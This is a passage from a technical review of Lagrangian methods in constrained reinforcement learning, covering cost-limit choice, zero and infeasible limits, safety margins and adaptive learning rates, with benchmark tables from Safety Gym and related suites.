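
The shape of the hopper's frontier conflicts with theory. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) shows that the best achievable return is a concave function of the limits, because for any two policies there is a third whose return and cost are both a weighted average of theirs. A true frontier therefore cannot steepen again as the limit loosens.

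Choosing between two policies at random before each episode averages their returns and costs per episode, weighted by how often each is used. On the hopper, the gradient update reached a return of 1,683 at a cost of 25, and a fixed multiplier reached 1,980 at a cost of 429. Using the fixed-multiplier policy in 80 percent of episodes and the other policy in the rest would give a return of about 1,920 at a cost of 348. At almost exactly the same cost, the PI update trained with a limit of 400 reached only 1,713. These averages have wide deviations, but they suggest that the sag in the hopper's curve comes from PPO failing to find the best policies at intermediate costs. Spoor and colleagues suspect that smoothing across noisy seeds caused a related irregularity in the hopper's λ-profile.

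Button's straight line causes a different problem, because no fixed penalty singles out the policy at the limit. Suppose each extra unit of cost adds m points of return. With a plain penalty below m, the agent does best at the high-cost end of the line, and above m, it does best at the low-cost end. At exactly m, every policy on the line is equally good.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and is rewarded for being in a third region between them. Choosing at random between the permitted moves solves the problem, but no fixed weighting of the rewards ensures that training finds this policy. Learning the multiplier doesn't ensure it either, because the policy at any one update may not be close to optimal. They therefore give the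 policy λ as an extra observation and keep updating λ after training. Under their assumptions, the agent then meets the requirements over time, and its average reward per step falls short of the best by at most η_λB²/2, where B bounds how far a single step's signal can be from its required average. With B = 1 and a dual step of 0.1, the shortfall is at most 0.05.

In the actual Button runs, the estimated λ* rose from 4.33 to 7.95 when the limit fell from 25 to 10, although a constant slope should give the same λ* at both limits. The likely reason is gradient balancing, under which λ no longer equals the reward traded for each unit of cost. The fixed multipliers in this study are therefore not slopes of the frontier. The penalty they apply also isn't quite constant, because the balancing factor changes during training.

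### The best method depends on the limit

Spoor and colleagues rank the methods by discarding any whose average cost exceeds the limit and taking the highest return among the rest. The table gives return and then cost, each with its standard deviation, for four of the eight tasks.

| Task, limit | Fixed multiplier | Gradient update | PI update | Best within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 10 | 5.8 ± 2.8; 8.5 ± 4.8 | 6.6 ± 3.1; 9.1 ± 2.5 | 22.3 ± 1.6; 27.5 ± 2.1 | Gradient |
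| Goal, 25 | 23.8 ± 0.9; 25.5 ± 1.8 | 22.8 ± 1.9; 25.5 ± 0.6 | 24.7 ± 0.7; 30.8 ± 2.0 | None |
| Button, 10 | 0.3 ± 0.6; 11.4 ± 2.1 | 0.5 ± 0.6; 7.8 ± 1.5 | 3.8 ± 1.0; 15.6 ± 4.3 | Gradient |
| Button, 25 | 3.8 ± 1.1; 14.1 ± 4.9 | 5.6 ± 0.9; 26.7 ± 2.3 | 5.4 ± 1.6; 24.9 ± 8.4 | PI |
| Half-cheetah, 25 | 2,862 ± 67; 4.8 ± 3.0 | 2,746 ± 541; 22.3 ± 15.1 | 2,965 ± 87; 16.8 ± 28.3 | PI |
| Half-cheetah, 400 | 4,089 ± 1,972; 284 ± 428 | 2,940 ± 534; 315 ± 191 | 3,366 ± 818; 387 ± 62 | Fixed |
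| Ant, 25 | −2,602 ± 6,697; 0.5 ± 1.0 | 3,387 ± 23; 27.8 ± 5.0 | 3,332 ± 73; 18.6 ± 7.6 | PI |
| Ant, 400 | 4,023 ± 982; 506 ± 296 | 2,727 ± 1,055; 323 ± 163 | 2,204 ± 4,392; 377 ± 132 | Gradient |

Across the 16 combinations of task and limit, the gradient update came first seven times, the PI update six times and the fixed multiplier twice. Only the walker had the same winner at both limits. The conclusion from testing these methods at one limit per task could therefore depend on which limit was chosen.

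The Goal task shows how much the pass-or-fail rule matters. At a limit of 10, the PI update earned more than three times the return of the gradient update, but its cost was nearly three times the limit. At a limit of 25, no method passed, although the fixed multiplier exceeded the limit by only 0.48 and the gradient update by only 0.52, each about 2 percent of the limit.

Several changes in rank come from differences too small to mean much. On Button at 25, the PI update won because its average cost was 0.15 below the limit, but with a standard deviation of 8.4 over ten runs, that average is uncertain by about 2.7. On the ant at 400, the gradient update beat the PI update by 523 points of return, but that difference is uncertain by about 1,400. The results are good evidence that a ranking from one limit is unreliable, but weaker evidence that one update rule suits tight limits and another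 suits loose ones.

The half-cheetah result at a limit of 400 shows how an average can mislead. The fixed multiplier won with an average cost of 284, but the standard deviation was 428. Since cost can't be negative, some runs must have had costs far above the average. Seven runs with no cost and three with a cost of 947 would produce nearly these figures. A user who trains one policy with this method could easily get one with twice the allowed cost.

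Loosening the cost limit from 25 to 400 didn't reliably raise the return. On the ant, the return fell with both learned multipliers. On the hopper, the gradient update gave a return of 1,683 at both limits, although its cost rose from 25 to 358. Any policy that meets the tighter limit also meets the looser one, so the best achievable return can't fall. The drop on the ant must therefore come from training, and the deviations in the table show that the ant runs also became much less consistent.

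### How the settings influenced the ranking

The PI update used K_P = K_I = 0.0001 throughout, with λ starting at 1. In OmniSafe, the library used for the experiments, the integral term starts at the initial λ and changes at each update by K_I times the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit. On Goal with a limit of 10, the estimated λ* is 4.67. For the integral term to rise from 1 to 4.67 in 1,750 updates, the cost must average 21 above the limit, and the runs ended 17.5 above it. With a limit of 25, the estimated λ* is 2.31, which requires an average excess of 7.5, and the runs ended 5.8 above the limit. The PI update's high returns on Goal therefore probably came from a penalty that was still too small when training stopped.

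The gradient update moved λ much faster than the PI update. With a dual step of 0.035, Adam would raise λ from 1 to 4.67 in about 105 updates. At an excess cost of 17.5, one plain gradient step would add 0.61 to λ, while the PI update's integral would grow by 0.00175.

A proportional gain of 0.0001 also provides almost no damping. Since K_P equals K_I, the proportional term adds only about as much to λ as a single update adds to the integral term. Stooke and colleagues used gains of 0.25 and 1 in the sweep that showed the benefit of PI control. Spoor and colleagues therefore provide little evidence about a well-damped PI update, and they acknowledge that they tried only one setting.

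On the velocity tasks, the same gains make the controller much faster. An excess of 400 moves the integral by 0.04 per update, slightly more than Adam's 0.035. The comparison between the two rules therefore depends on the size of the costs. It also depends on the starting value. On Circle, where the estimates of λ* were 0.8 and 1.07, the PI update started at 1, so it hardly had to move, and it met both limits.

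Runs with fixed multipliers also often missed their target cost. At a limit of 25, their costs were between 0.5 and 6.3 on the four velocity tasks and 4.8 on Circle. Spoor and colleagues attribute these runs' small deviations from the frontier to smoothing, which could also explain the low costs. If cost drops from several hundred to almost nothing over a narrow range of λ, smoothing spreads out the drop, and the smoothed curve crosses 25 where the real cost is already near zero. On the hopper at a limit of 400, the estimate of λ* was 0.07, which is below the smallest multiplier in the sweep, so it was presumably extrapolated.

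This affects one finding from the first version, which started λ at 0.001 and reported that the gradient update outperformed the best fixed multiplier on Button and Push. In the revised results at a limit of 25, the gradient update still earned more reward on Button, but its cost was 26.7, compared with 14.1 for the fixed multiplier. On Push, the fixed multiplier earned slightly more reward (5.0 against 4.4, with deviations of 3.5 and 2.1), and both methods exceeded the cost limit. Neither comparison shows that learning the multiplier gives a better policy at equal cost.

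All of these frontiers were measured with PPO. In a preliminary test on Circle, Spoor and colleagues trained a Lagrangian version of SAC with 15 fixed multipliers and five seeds. Its frontier had a different shape from PPO's, and PPO achieved the better trade-off. The task has only one true frontier, so at least one of the two curves must lie below it. A slope measured with one algorithm may therefore be a poor measure of how restrictive a limit is for another. The SAC runs also used larger networks and a policy learning rate 60 times lower, so the difference may not come from the algorithm alone.

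### Which limits to test

Spoor and colleagues recommend evaluating every method at several limits, some where the frontier is steep and some where it is flatter.

| Task | Recommended cost limits |
|---|---|
| Circle | 20 and 150 |
| Goal | 15 and 40 |
| Button | 50 and 150 |
| Push | 10 and 50 |
| Hopper | 5, 200 and 400 |
| Walker, half-cheetah, ant | 5 and 400 |

The advice to use several limits is better supported than the particular numbers. The runs with learned multipliers used only 5 of these 17 limits: 10 on Push and 400 on each of the four velocity tasks. Button's frontier has a nearly constant slope, so there are no distinct steep and flat regions from which to choose limits. On the hopper, a limit of 400 falls where the frontier steepens again, so results at that limit may mostly reflect how well an algorithm escapes poor policies.

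Benchmarks have generally not followed the advice. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, compares PPO-Lagrangian with several other methods and classifies a policy as safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25.

### Training below the limit one needs

Individual runs can exceed a cost limit even when the average across runs meets it, so Spoor and colleagues ask whether users should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. They leave the question open, but the standard deviations they report can be used to estimate the margin. If the costs of different runs are normally distributed around the training limit, half of the runs exceed it. For 90 percent of runs to stay below 25, the training limit has to be 1.28 standard deviations below 25.

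Given the gradient update's deviations at a limit of 25, this means training with limits of about 24.3 on Goal, 22.1 on Button and 5.7 on the half-cheetah. These figures assume that the deviation stays the same at the lower limit. They also assume a normal distribution, which is a poor fit for the half-cheetah because its costs vary so widely.

How much a margin reduces return depends on its size and the slope of the frontier. On Goal, a margin of 0.7 would reduce the return of 22.8 by about 0.7 points. The half-cheetah needs a far larger margin, but it may lose very little return. The fixed multiplier's return was 2,862 at a cost of 4.8, slightly higher than the gradient update's return at a cost of 22.3.

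A margin helps only if training with the stricter limit lowers the policy's cost. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) reports runs of a PPO-Lagrangian baseline at limits of 15, 25 and 35 on the hardest level of FormulaOne, a simulated racing task. The violation grew as the limit tightened. Part of that increase may be arithmetic, since a policy whose cost stays the same exceeds a limit of 15 by 10 more than it exceeds a limit of 25. Each limit was also tested with only one seed and a million training steps, which may have been too few steps for the multiplier to take effect. Still, if a policy already exceeds the limit it was trained with, users can't count on a stricter limit to lower its cost.

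## Cost limits of zero and limits that cannot be met

Spoor and colleagues tested only limits above zero. In some applications, such as a robot working next to people, any cost counts as a failure, so the obvious limit is zero. Because cost is never negative, the average can be zero only if every episode is free of cost. A zero limit on the average is therefore equivalent to safety in every state the agent visits, as He, Zhao and Liu (2023) point out in *AutoCost*.

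### A multiplier that can only rise

With d = 0, the dual update becomes:

λ ← λ + η_λ J_C(π)

The multiplier rises whenever there is any cost and stays where it is when there is none. Nothing lowers it.

In the toy problem, where the robot earns 6x − x² at speed x and its cost is x, the robot can meet a limit of zero only by standing still. If the policy settles before each dual update and the dual step is 1, λ moves halfway from its current value to 6 at each update. The cost falls from 3 to about 0.003 in ten updates but never reaches zero. If the policy lags behind λ, λ can overshoot 6, after which it cannot come back down.

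This overshoot does no harm in the exact problem, because a policy without cost incurs no penalty however large λ is, and standing still is the best choice for every λ of 6 or more. It does matter in training, because policies such as PPO's choose actions partly at random, so some cost usually remains. A large λ also magnifies the noise in cost estimates. Adam with a learning rate of 0.035 can raise λ to 17.5 in 500 updates. With the usual division by 1 + λ, reward then gets a weight of 5 percent in the policy update. Like the overshoot, a starting value of λ that is too high is permanent.

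*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the extreme case of a multiplier that responds fully to a fixed policy. The multiplier λ jumps from zero to its cap λ_max when cost exceeds the limit, so at a limit of zero, any cost raises it to the cap. Adding a penalty of (m/2)λ² makes the response continuous, because the best multiplier is then the cost above the limit divided by m, up to the cap. λ can now fall again, but at a limit of zero it reaches zero when the cost does, so some cost must remain to keep λ positive. In the toy problem, the robot settles at a speed of 0.5 for m = 0.1 and about 0.06 for m = 0.01.

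### The Slater condition and the bound on λ*

No policy can have a cost below zero, so the Slater condition fails at a limit of zero. With it goes the upper bound on λ*, which has a short derivation. Let π* be the best policy within the limit, and let π̃ be a policy whose cost is at least ξ below the limit, where ξ > 0 is called the slack. With zero duality gap, J(π*) equals the highest value that the Lagrangian reaches over all policies at λ*. That value is at least as high as the one for π̃:

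J(π*) ≥ J(π̃) − λ* (J_C(π̃) − d) ≥ J(π̃) + λ* ξ

Rearranging gives:

λ* ≤ (J(π*) − J(π̃)) / ξ

*Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Ying, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses this bound to choose a cap for the multiplier, adding 1 to leave room above λ*. When the cost limit is zero, there is no slack to divide by, so the bound gives no cap.

A finite multiplier can still exist when the guarantee no longer holds. The table compares the toy robot with a second robot that earns a reward of √x at speed x. The bound uses standing still as the safe policy, which has zero cost, so the slack equals the limit.

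| Limit d | λ* for 6x − x² | Bound | λ* for √x | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 5.98 | 5.99 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 5.9998 | 5.9999 | 50 | 100 |
| 0 | 6 | none | none | none |

For the second robot, λ* is 1/(2√d), which grows without bound as the limit approaches zero. At any multiplier λ the robot drives at speed 1/(4λ²), so no finite penalty stops it completely. Starting from λ = 1, with a dual step of 1 and a policy that converges between updates, it takes about 165 updates to bring the cost down to 0.01 and about 167,000 to reach 0.0001.

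There is no duality gap even here. The best penalized value is 1/(4λ), which approaches the correct reward of zero as λ grows. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) derives a zero gap from the Slater condition and a concave curve of best reward against the limit. Both robots have concave curves, but at a cost limit of zero, no finite multiplier attains the optimum for the second robot.

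Unlike the second robot's problem, a problem with finitely many states and actions always has a finite slope at zero. It can be written as a linear program over how often the policy takes each action in each state, and the best reward in a linear program is a piecewise linear function of the limit. The slope can still be very large. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 extra point per episode and causes a collision, with a cost of 1, in one episode out of 1,000. The agent gains 1,000 points per unit of expected cost, so λ has to exceed 1,000 before the agent gives up the shortcut. If λ rises by 0.035 per update, that takes almost 29,000 updates.

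In theory, too, an algorithm that may not exceed the limit needs more episodes when the slack is small. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) studies problems with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. To come within ε of the best reward, its algorithm needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes if it may exceed the limit by up to ε, and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if it may not exceed the limit at all, where ζ is the slack. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the second figure is (H/ζ)² times the first. With 100-step episodes, that factor is 100 for a slack of 10 and 10,000 for a slack of 1.

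### Zero and negative limits on Safety Gym

He et al. trained PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimization (CPO) on Safety Gym with very low cost limits. With a limit of 0.5, both methods brought the average cost down to 0.5. With a limit of zero, neither reached zero, even after training had converged.

The next experiments used negative limits, which no policy can meet. CPO had almost no violations at a limit of −0.1 and none at −1, but its reward dropped considerably. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a limit of zero.

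He and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two methods use the limit. When the limit is unreachable, CPO's updates use only the constraint, while PPO-Lagrangian keeps applying about the same penalty as before. The choice of optimizer may also contribute. If the remaining cost is 0.5, lowering the limit from 0 to −1 triples the excess, so plain gradient steps would raise λ three times as fast, but Adam's steps would hardly change. With enough updates, λ should still grow until reward no longer affects PPO-Lagrangian's updates either, so the result probably also depends on run length.

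Two years earlier, *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021) had found the same failure at a limit of zero. The paper tested CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and a Lagrangian version of a related policy-gradient method in four Safety Gym environments, with five seeds each. All three methods still had a small, persistent cost. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the cost signal, which arrives only after the agent has entered danger. An agent that stops violating the constraint also stops collecting examples of what to avoid, so it needs occasional violations to keep getting them.

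Ganai and colleagues saw a different failure, in which PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of zero had few violations but earned almost no reward. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which proposes a method for zero-cost problems, describes both outcomes as common with Lagrangian penalties, with unsafe policies when the penalty is small and overcautious ones when it is large. Since λ can only rise at a limit of zero, the outcome plausibly depends on how large λ is when training stops. A sweep of the dual step size at a limit of zero would test this.

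### Changing the cost instead of the limit

He and colleagues concluded that the cost function had to change. They first assigned a cost to every step that brought the robot closer to the nearest obstacle. PPO-Lagrangian then came close to zero violations with satisfactory reward, while CPO reached zero violations quickly but earned little reward. A version that also subtracted cost when the robot moved away failed with both methods. With a single obstacle, this cost adds up to the distance at the start minus the distance at the end, so the robot can drive through a hazard and still meet the limit.

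AutoCost automatically searches for an extra cost to add to the original one. Each candidate is a neural network with 41 parameters that computes the extra cost from the robot's obstacle sensor readings. Each generation has 50 candidates, and the program trains one CPO agent and one PPO-Lagrangian agent with each, for a total of 100 training runs. It then keeps the 10 percent of candidates with the lowest true cost and mutates them. Once more than 10 percent reach zero true cost, it selects among those by reward.

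He et al. ran this search on one task, Goal with hazards and the Point robot. The resulting network brought both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian to zero violations on that task and on three other combinations of task and obstacle, over five seeds. It also worked for both methods with the Car robot. With the four-legged Doggo robot, it worked only for PPO-Lagrangian, because CPO failed to learn the task. Reward was lower than without the extra cost.

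The network assigns cost to positions just outside a hazard, which acts as a safety margin. The largest hand-tuned margin discussed (labeled 3x) also eliminated violations, but the agent earned much less reward.

The true cost fell to the limit of zero, but the combined cost could not, because the network uses a sigmoid to keep its output from being negative, and a sigmoid is always above zero. The multiplier λ therefore still cannot fall. AutoCost succeeds because the remaining violations occur beside the hazard instead of inside it, but a much longer run might still push λ high enough to hurt the reward.

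Ma and colleagues instead constrain a safety index, a number that rises as danger approaches. For collision avoidance it is:

φ = σ + d_min^n − d^n − k ḋ

In this formula, d is the distance to the obstacle (not the cost limit), d_min is the required distance, and ḋ is the rate at which d increases. The designer chooses σ, n and k. With σ = 0.1, n = k = 1 and d_min = 1, a robot 2 meters away that approaches at 0.5 meters per second has an index of −0.4. If it approaches at 2 meters per second, the index is 1.1, which indicates danger before any collision.

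Ma and colleagues require the index at the next step to be below max(φ − η, 0), where η is a small positive number. A robot that does better than required makes the constraint value negative, so the multiplier can fall again. The method reached zero violations in all four Safety Gym environments but earned less reward than some baselines that drove across hazards. In a driving simulation, costs still occurred at a rate of about 0.5 percent. Ma and colleagues attribute these costs to other vehicles hitting the agent's car after it had stopped.

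*Learning When to Act* (2026) compares a learned Lagrangian penalty with an override that replaces unsafe actions before they are carried out. The agent controls simulated systems and also decides how long to wait between control updates. On a quadrotor, the Lagrangian baseline had hard violations of up to 35.4 percent even at its best checkpoint, and its final model reached 59.35 percent. On a pendulum, the final figure was 43.49 ± 48.55 percent, a spread so wide that some runs must have been almost entirely safe while others violated the constraint most of the time. The override had no hard violations by construction, but it must predict one step ahead whether an action is unsafe.

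### An impossible constraint

A positive limit can also be impossible to meet. Roy and colleagues tested this with one of their game characters. For the first 7.5 million training steps, they required the character never to touch the ground, which was impossible. For the last 2.5 million steps, they replaced this requirement with a feasible constraint. The experiment imitates a task in which the agent needs a long time to discover an acceptable behavior.

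With ordinary multipliers, λ kept growing, the critic's loss diverged and performance collapsed. Roy and colleagues attribute the collapse to ever larger policy updates, since the penalty grows with λ. When the multipliers and the reward's weight were normalized so that together they summed to one, both λ and the critic's loss stayed bounded.

Normalization does not make the constraint easier to meet, nor does it bound z, the stored number from which the program computes the weight. If z rises to 10 above the reward's fixed value a₀, the reward's weight falls to 0.00005. The agent then works almost entirely on the constraint, and z has to fall before the reward can noticeably influence training again.

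*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) argues that if every policy's cost exceeds the limit, the gradient for the multiplier λ is always positive, which drives λ to infinity. This argument requires the excess to stay above some fixed positive amount, as it does when even the safest policy is clearly over the limit. For example, if the lowest achievable cost is 30 and the limit is 25, plain gradient steps of size 0.035 raise λ by at least 0.175 per update, or 87.5 over 500 updates. A positive gradient alone is not enough, since λ converges to 6 in the toy problem with a limit of zero, even though the excess is positive at every update.

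A rising multiplier can mean either that the limit is impossible to meet or that the policy is slow to learn. Training an agent only to reduce cost is a rough way to check which. If its cost falls below the limit, the limit is achievable, and the difference is a usable estimate of the slack. If it doesn't, the limit may be impossible, or training may have failed to find the safest policy.

### Small positive limits

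A limit slightly above zero restores the Slater condition if some policy has zero cost. Roy and colleagues express such limits as frequencies, for example by requiring the character to stay off forbidden terrain 99 percent of the time. A designer can judge that figure more easily than a total cost.

With a small positive cost limit, the multiplier can fall, but only slowly. With plain gradient steps of size 0.035, a drop from 10 to 4 takes at least about 1,714 updates when the limit is 0.1, compared with about 7 when the limit is 25.

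Dividing the excess by the limit, as Simsir and colleagues do, makes λ fall faster, but it also makes λ rise faster by the same factor. Their rule also requires a limit above zero. With a limit of 0.1, a cost of 25 is a relative excess of 249. If the dual step is 0.01, that measurement raises λ by 2.49. Undoing the increase takes at least 249 updates, even if the cost is zero in all of them.

Compliance with a small limit is also hard to measure. Suppose a policy causes one unsafe step in every ten episodes on average, and the program estimates its cost from a batch of 20 episodes. The average batch contains two unsafe steps. If they occur independently, about one batch in seven contains none, and the policy looks perfectly safe. Unsafe steps usually come in clusters, since a robot inside a hazard tends to stay there for several steps, so batches with no unsafe steps are more common than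 this.

### Tightening by a margin

When the cost limit leaves slack, training can use a stricter limit to allow for errors. Ying and colleagues replace the limit d with d − δ, where the margin δ is smaller than the slack ξ, so the tightened problem still satisfies the Slater condition.

The known safe policy π̃ also shows how much reward the margin can cost. Using it in a fraction δ/ξ of episodes and the best policy in the rest lowers the average cost by at least δ. The reward lost is therefore at most:

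(δ/ξ) × (J(π*) − J(π̃))

In the toy problem with a limit of 1, a margin of 0.1 can reduce the reward by at most 0.5 points. The actual reduction is 0.41.

Without a margin, the average excess in their algorithm shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/3) over T updates. A margin of the same order cancels this excess, and the loss of reward shrinks at the same rate as before. They prove that the average violation is then exactly zero for large enough T. As in Ding and colleagues' result, some policies during training can still be unsafe even when the average violation is zero.

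*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) reduces the margin gradually during training. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the margin is proportional to t^(−1/6) after t episodes, so halving it takes 64 times as many episodes. The proof also caps each multiplier at 4H divided by the slack. The proof's constants are far too large for practical use. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10-step episodes, one constraint and a slack of 1, the prescribed margin takes more than 10³² episodes to fall to half the slack.

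With several constraints, a single policy must keep its costs strictly below all the limits at once. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) defines a policy's margin as its smallest margin on any constraint, and the slack as the largest margin any policy achieves. A policy whose costs are 5 below one limit and 0.1 below another has a margin of only 0.1.

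None of this works at a limit of zero, because the slack is zero and the margin would have to be smaller than that. A designer can still put the margin into the cost itself, as AutoCost does with its extra cost around hazards.

When the slack is positive but unknown, the agent can estimate it during training. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) starts from a policy with a known margin and searches for one with a larger margin. It keeps an optimistic estimate of the largest achievable margin and a pessimistic estimate of the selected policy's margin. If the optimistic estimate is 8, the search ends once either the starting policy's known margin or the pessimistic estimate for the selected policy is at least 4. The reward lost in later learning scales with one over the true slack, so halving the slack about doubles the loss.

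## Learning rates and thresholds that adjust themselves

*Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Onyejizu et al., 2024) adjusts the policy's learning rate rather than the multiplier's settings, because the best learning rate depends on the multiplier λ. The paper first shows this on CarRun, where a simulated car earns reward for driving toward a target and incurs cost for speeding or leaving its lane. With λ fixed at 1, PPO-Lagrangian did better with a learning rate of 0.0006 than with 0.0003, and the lower rate left the cost above the limit of 10. With λ fixed at 5, the lower rate did better.

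### Why a larger multiplier calls for smaller steps

In the toy problem used so far, the best policy step size does not depend on λ. The slope of the penalized reward, 6 − 2x − λ, shifts with λ but always falls at a rate of 2 as x grows. Suppose instead that the cost is the square of the speed, x², with the limit still at 1. The slope is then 6 − 2x − 2λx, which falls at a rate of 2(1 + λ), so the best step size now depends on λ. The best speed within the limit is still 1, and λ* is 2.

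At λ = 0, a policy step size of 0.5 moves x from any speed to the best speed, 3, in one update. At λ = 2, the best speed is 1, and the same step size moves x from 1.1 to 0.8, then to 1.4 and 0.2, doubling its distance from the best speed each time. For a given λ, x converges only if the step size is smaller than 1/(1 + λ).

Chen and colleagues express this with a bound on how fast the slope can change:

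L(λ) = L_R + λ L_C

L_R is the bound for the reward and L_C the bound for the cost. They also assume that the penalized objective curves at a rate of at least μ everywhere (strong convexity, after a change of sign). They derive two upper bounds on the error that remains after one policy update, and each bound has its own best step size:

InvLin: η_θ = 1 / (2 L(λ))

InvQua: η_θ = μ / (2 L(λ)²)

In the toy problem with squared cost, L_R, L_C and μ are all 2. InvLin gives a step of 0.25 at λ = 0 and 0.083 at λ = 2, and each step halves the distance to the best speed. InvQua also gives 0.25 at λ = 0 but only 0.028 at λ = 2, which removes a sixth of the distance. Both rules give smaller steps than this problem needs, since a step of 1/L(λ) would reach the best speed in one update.

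Nobody knows L_R, L_C or μ for a neural network, so the practical version replaces them with constants that the user chooses:

InvLin: η_θ = H₁ / (λ + H₂)

InvQua: η_θ = H₁′ / (λ + H₂′)²

Matching the formulas shows that H₂ stands for L_R/L_C. Multiplying every reward by ten should therefore multiply H₂ by ten, so the rule still depends on the units of reward and cost. Chen and colleagues set H₂ to 3 for PPO. With that value, InvLin halves the learning rate as λ goes from 1 to 5, which is the same ratio as between the two rates in their opening experiment.

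### What the theorems guarantee

For the ordinary dual update with step size η_λ, Chen and colleagues bound how far the best multiplier found in K updates is from optimal, measured by the value of the penalized problem. The gap is at most:

(λ0 − λ*)² / (2 η_λ K) + η_λ G² / 2 + average policy error

G bounds the size of the excess cost, and the policy error is how far each update falls short of the best policy for the current λ. If each step costs at most 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the limit is 10, then G is 110. With η_λ = 0.0005, λ0 = 0 and λ* = 4, the first term takes 16,000 updates to fall to 1, while the second stays at about 3 regardless of the length of the run.

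They also prove that, in the long run, the average reward falls short of the best by at most the last two terms and the average cost stays within the limit. The proof requires the Slater condition and must also require the average policy error to stay bounded, because a policy that never learned would keep its initial cost. The adaptive rates minimize bounds on this error, but the theorems do not guarantee that it vanishes.

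Chen and colleagues acknowledge that strong convexity generally fails in reinforcement learning and suggest that it may hold near a local optimum. In their experiments, they also replace the ordinary dual update with a PID update, which their theorems do not cover.

### Four tasks and a twentyfold range of rates

The experiments used Bullet-Safety-Gym, another suite of simulated robots. A ball and a car each perform Run, described above, and a version of Circle that confines the robot to a zone narrower than the circle. Chen and colleagues compared the adaptive rates with constant learning rates of 0.0001, 0.00025, 0.0005 and 0.001, using a limit of 10 and five seeds per configuration.

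With PPO, both adaptive rates beat every constant rate on the two Circle tasks and roughly matched the best constant rate on the two Run tasks. The lowest constant rate did worst on all four tasks, and the highest often made return and cost fluctuate. The adaptive rates used the same constants on all four tasks and added no noticeable running time.

The supplement to *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* repeats the comparison using DDPG, an off-policy method. The adaptive rates again matched or beat the best constant rate, and no constant rate worked well on every task. However, H₁ and H₁′ were three times their PPO values, and H₂ and H₂′ were also larger, so one set of values did not serve both algorithms.

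Chen and colleagues tested robustness to the base rate only on CarRun with PPO. They multiplied a constant rate of 0.00025, InvLin's H₁ of 0.001 and InvQua's H₁′ of 0.015 by the same factors. The table gives return, then cost, each with its spread over five runs.

| Factor | Constant rate | InvLin | InvQua |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 421 ± 41; 9.6 ± 4.9 | 502 ± 27; 8.8 ± 5.2 | 514 ± 7; 11.5 ± 4.6 |
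| 0.32 | 493 ± 16; 7.7 ± 5.3 | 511 ± 23; 11.5 ± 7.2 | 510 ± 29; 8.9 ± 5.7 |
| 0.4 | 510 ± 14; 9.2 ± 6.1 | 526 ± 4; 18.4 ± 8.4 | 520 ± 12; 8.0 ± 5.7 |
| 1 | 538 ± 9; 12.5 ± 11.0 | 538 ± 11; 10.0 ± 6.0 | 545 ± 5; 13.4 ± 4.8 |
| 1.6 | 545 ± 5; 15.2 ± 7.5 | 548 ± 9; 14.3 ± 7.2 | 548 ± 8; 16.0 ± 11.9 |
| 2.4 | 540 ± 19; 10.0 ± 10.9 | 528 ± 29; 4.7 ± 5.7 | 542 ± 9; 8.3 ± 8.3 |
| 3.2 | 536 ± 13; 6.4 ± 8.3 | 545 ± 8; 10.7 ± 5.7 | 538 ± 12; 5.7 ± 7.0 |
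| 4 | 530 ± 16; 1.3 ± 1.1 | 534 ± 20; 9.6 ± 10.5 | 534 ± 20; 7.7 ± 11.5 |

Averaged over all eight factors, the return was 514 with a constant rate, 529 with InvLin and 531 with InvQua. Most of this difference comes from the lowest factor, without which the averages are 527, 533 and 534. The adaptive rates didn't make the limit easier to meet. Average cost was below 10 at five factors with a constant rate, four with InvLin and five with InvQua.

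According to the theory, adaptation should help most when a constant rate is too high, but here it helped most when the rate was too low. InvLin's rate is higher than the matching constant rate when λ is below 1, and InvQua's is higher when λ is below about 1.7. If λ mostly stayed that low, the adaptive runs may have done better simply because they took larger steps.

The code makes it even harder to tell what the adaptation contributed. Chen and colleagues used the default settings of FSRL, which divides the policy's loss by 1 + λ. In the toy problem with squared cost, that division alone makes the best step the same at every λ. FSRL also uses Adam, which largely removes the effect of the gradient's overall size on the update. Its PPO agent uses a single learning rate for the policy and the critics, so the adaptive rule probably also slowed the critics whenever λ rose.

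The method replaces one setting, the constant policy rate, with two, H₁ and H₂. The user still chooses the multiplier's three PID gains, which Chen and colleagues kept at FSRL's defaults. They varied H₂ by up to 20 percent in either direction, again only on CarRun. Returns stayed between 531 and 547, and costs ranged from 5.8 to 13.3. This is a mild test, since raising H₂ from 3 to 3.6 lowers InvLin's rate by only 13 percent at λ = 1.

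### Learning the multiplier's step size

Meta-gradients are a more general way to adjust a setting during training. The program takes an ordinary training step, evaluates the result with a separate outer objective, and differentiates that objective through the step to compute how the setting should change.

Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, applied this to the dual step size. Their method, MetaL, updates the multiplier by:

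λ′ = max(0, λ + η₁ e^z (J_C − d))

The program learns z, which controls λ's step size, by minimizing an outer objective, the critic's squared prediction error on a held-out batch. The critic predicts reward minus λ′ times cost. Suppose cost is above the limit and the critic's prediction for a costly action is too low. A larger λ′ would lower the true value toward the prediction, so z generally rises and λ grows faster. If the prediction is too high, z generally falls. The step size therefore depends directly on the critic's errors and only indirectly on safety.

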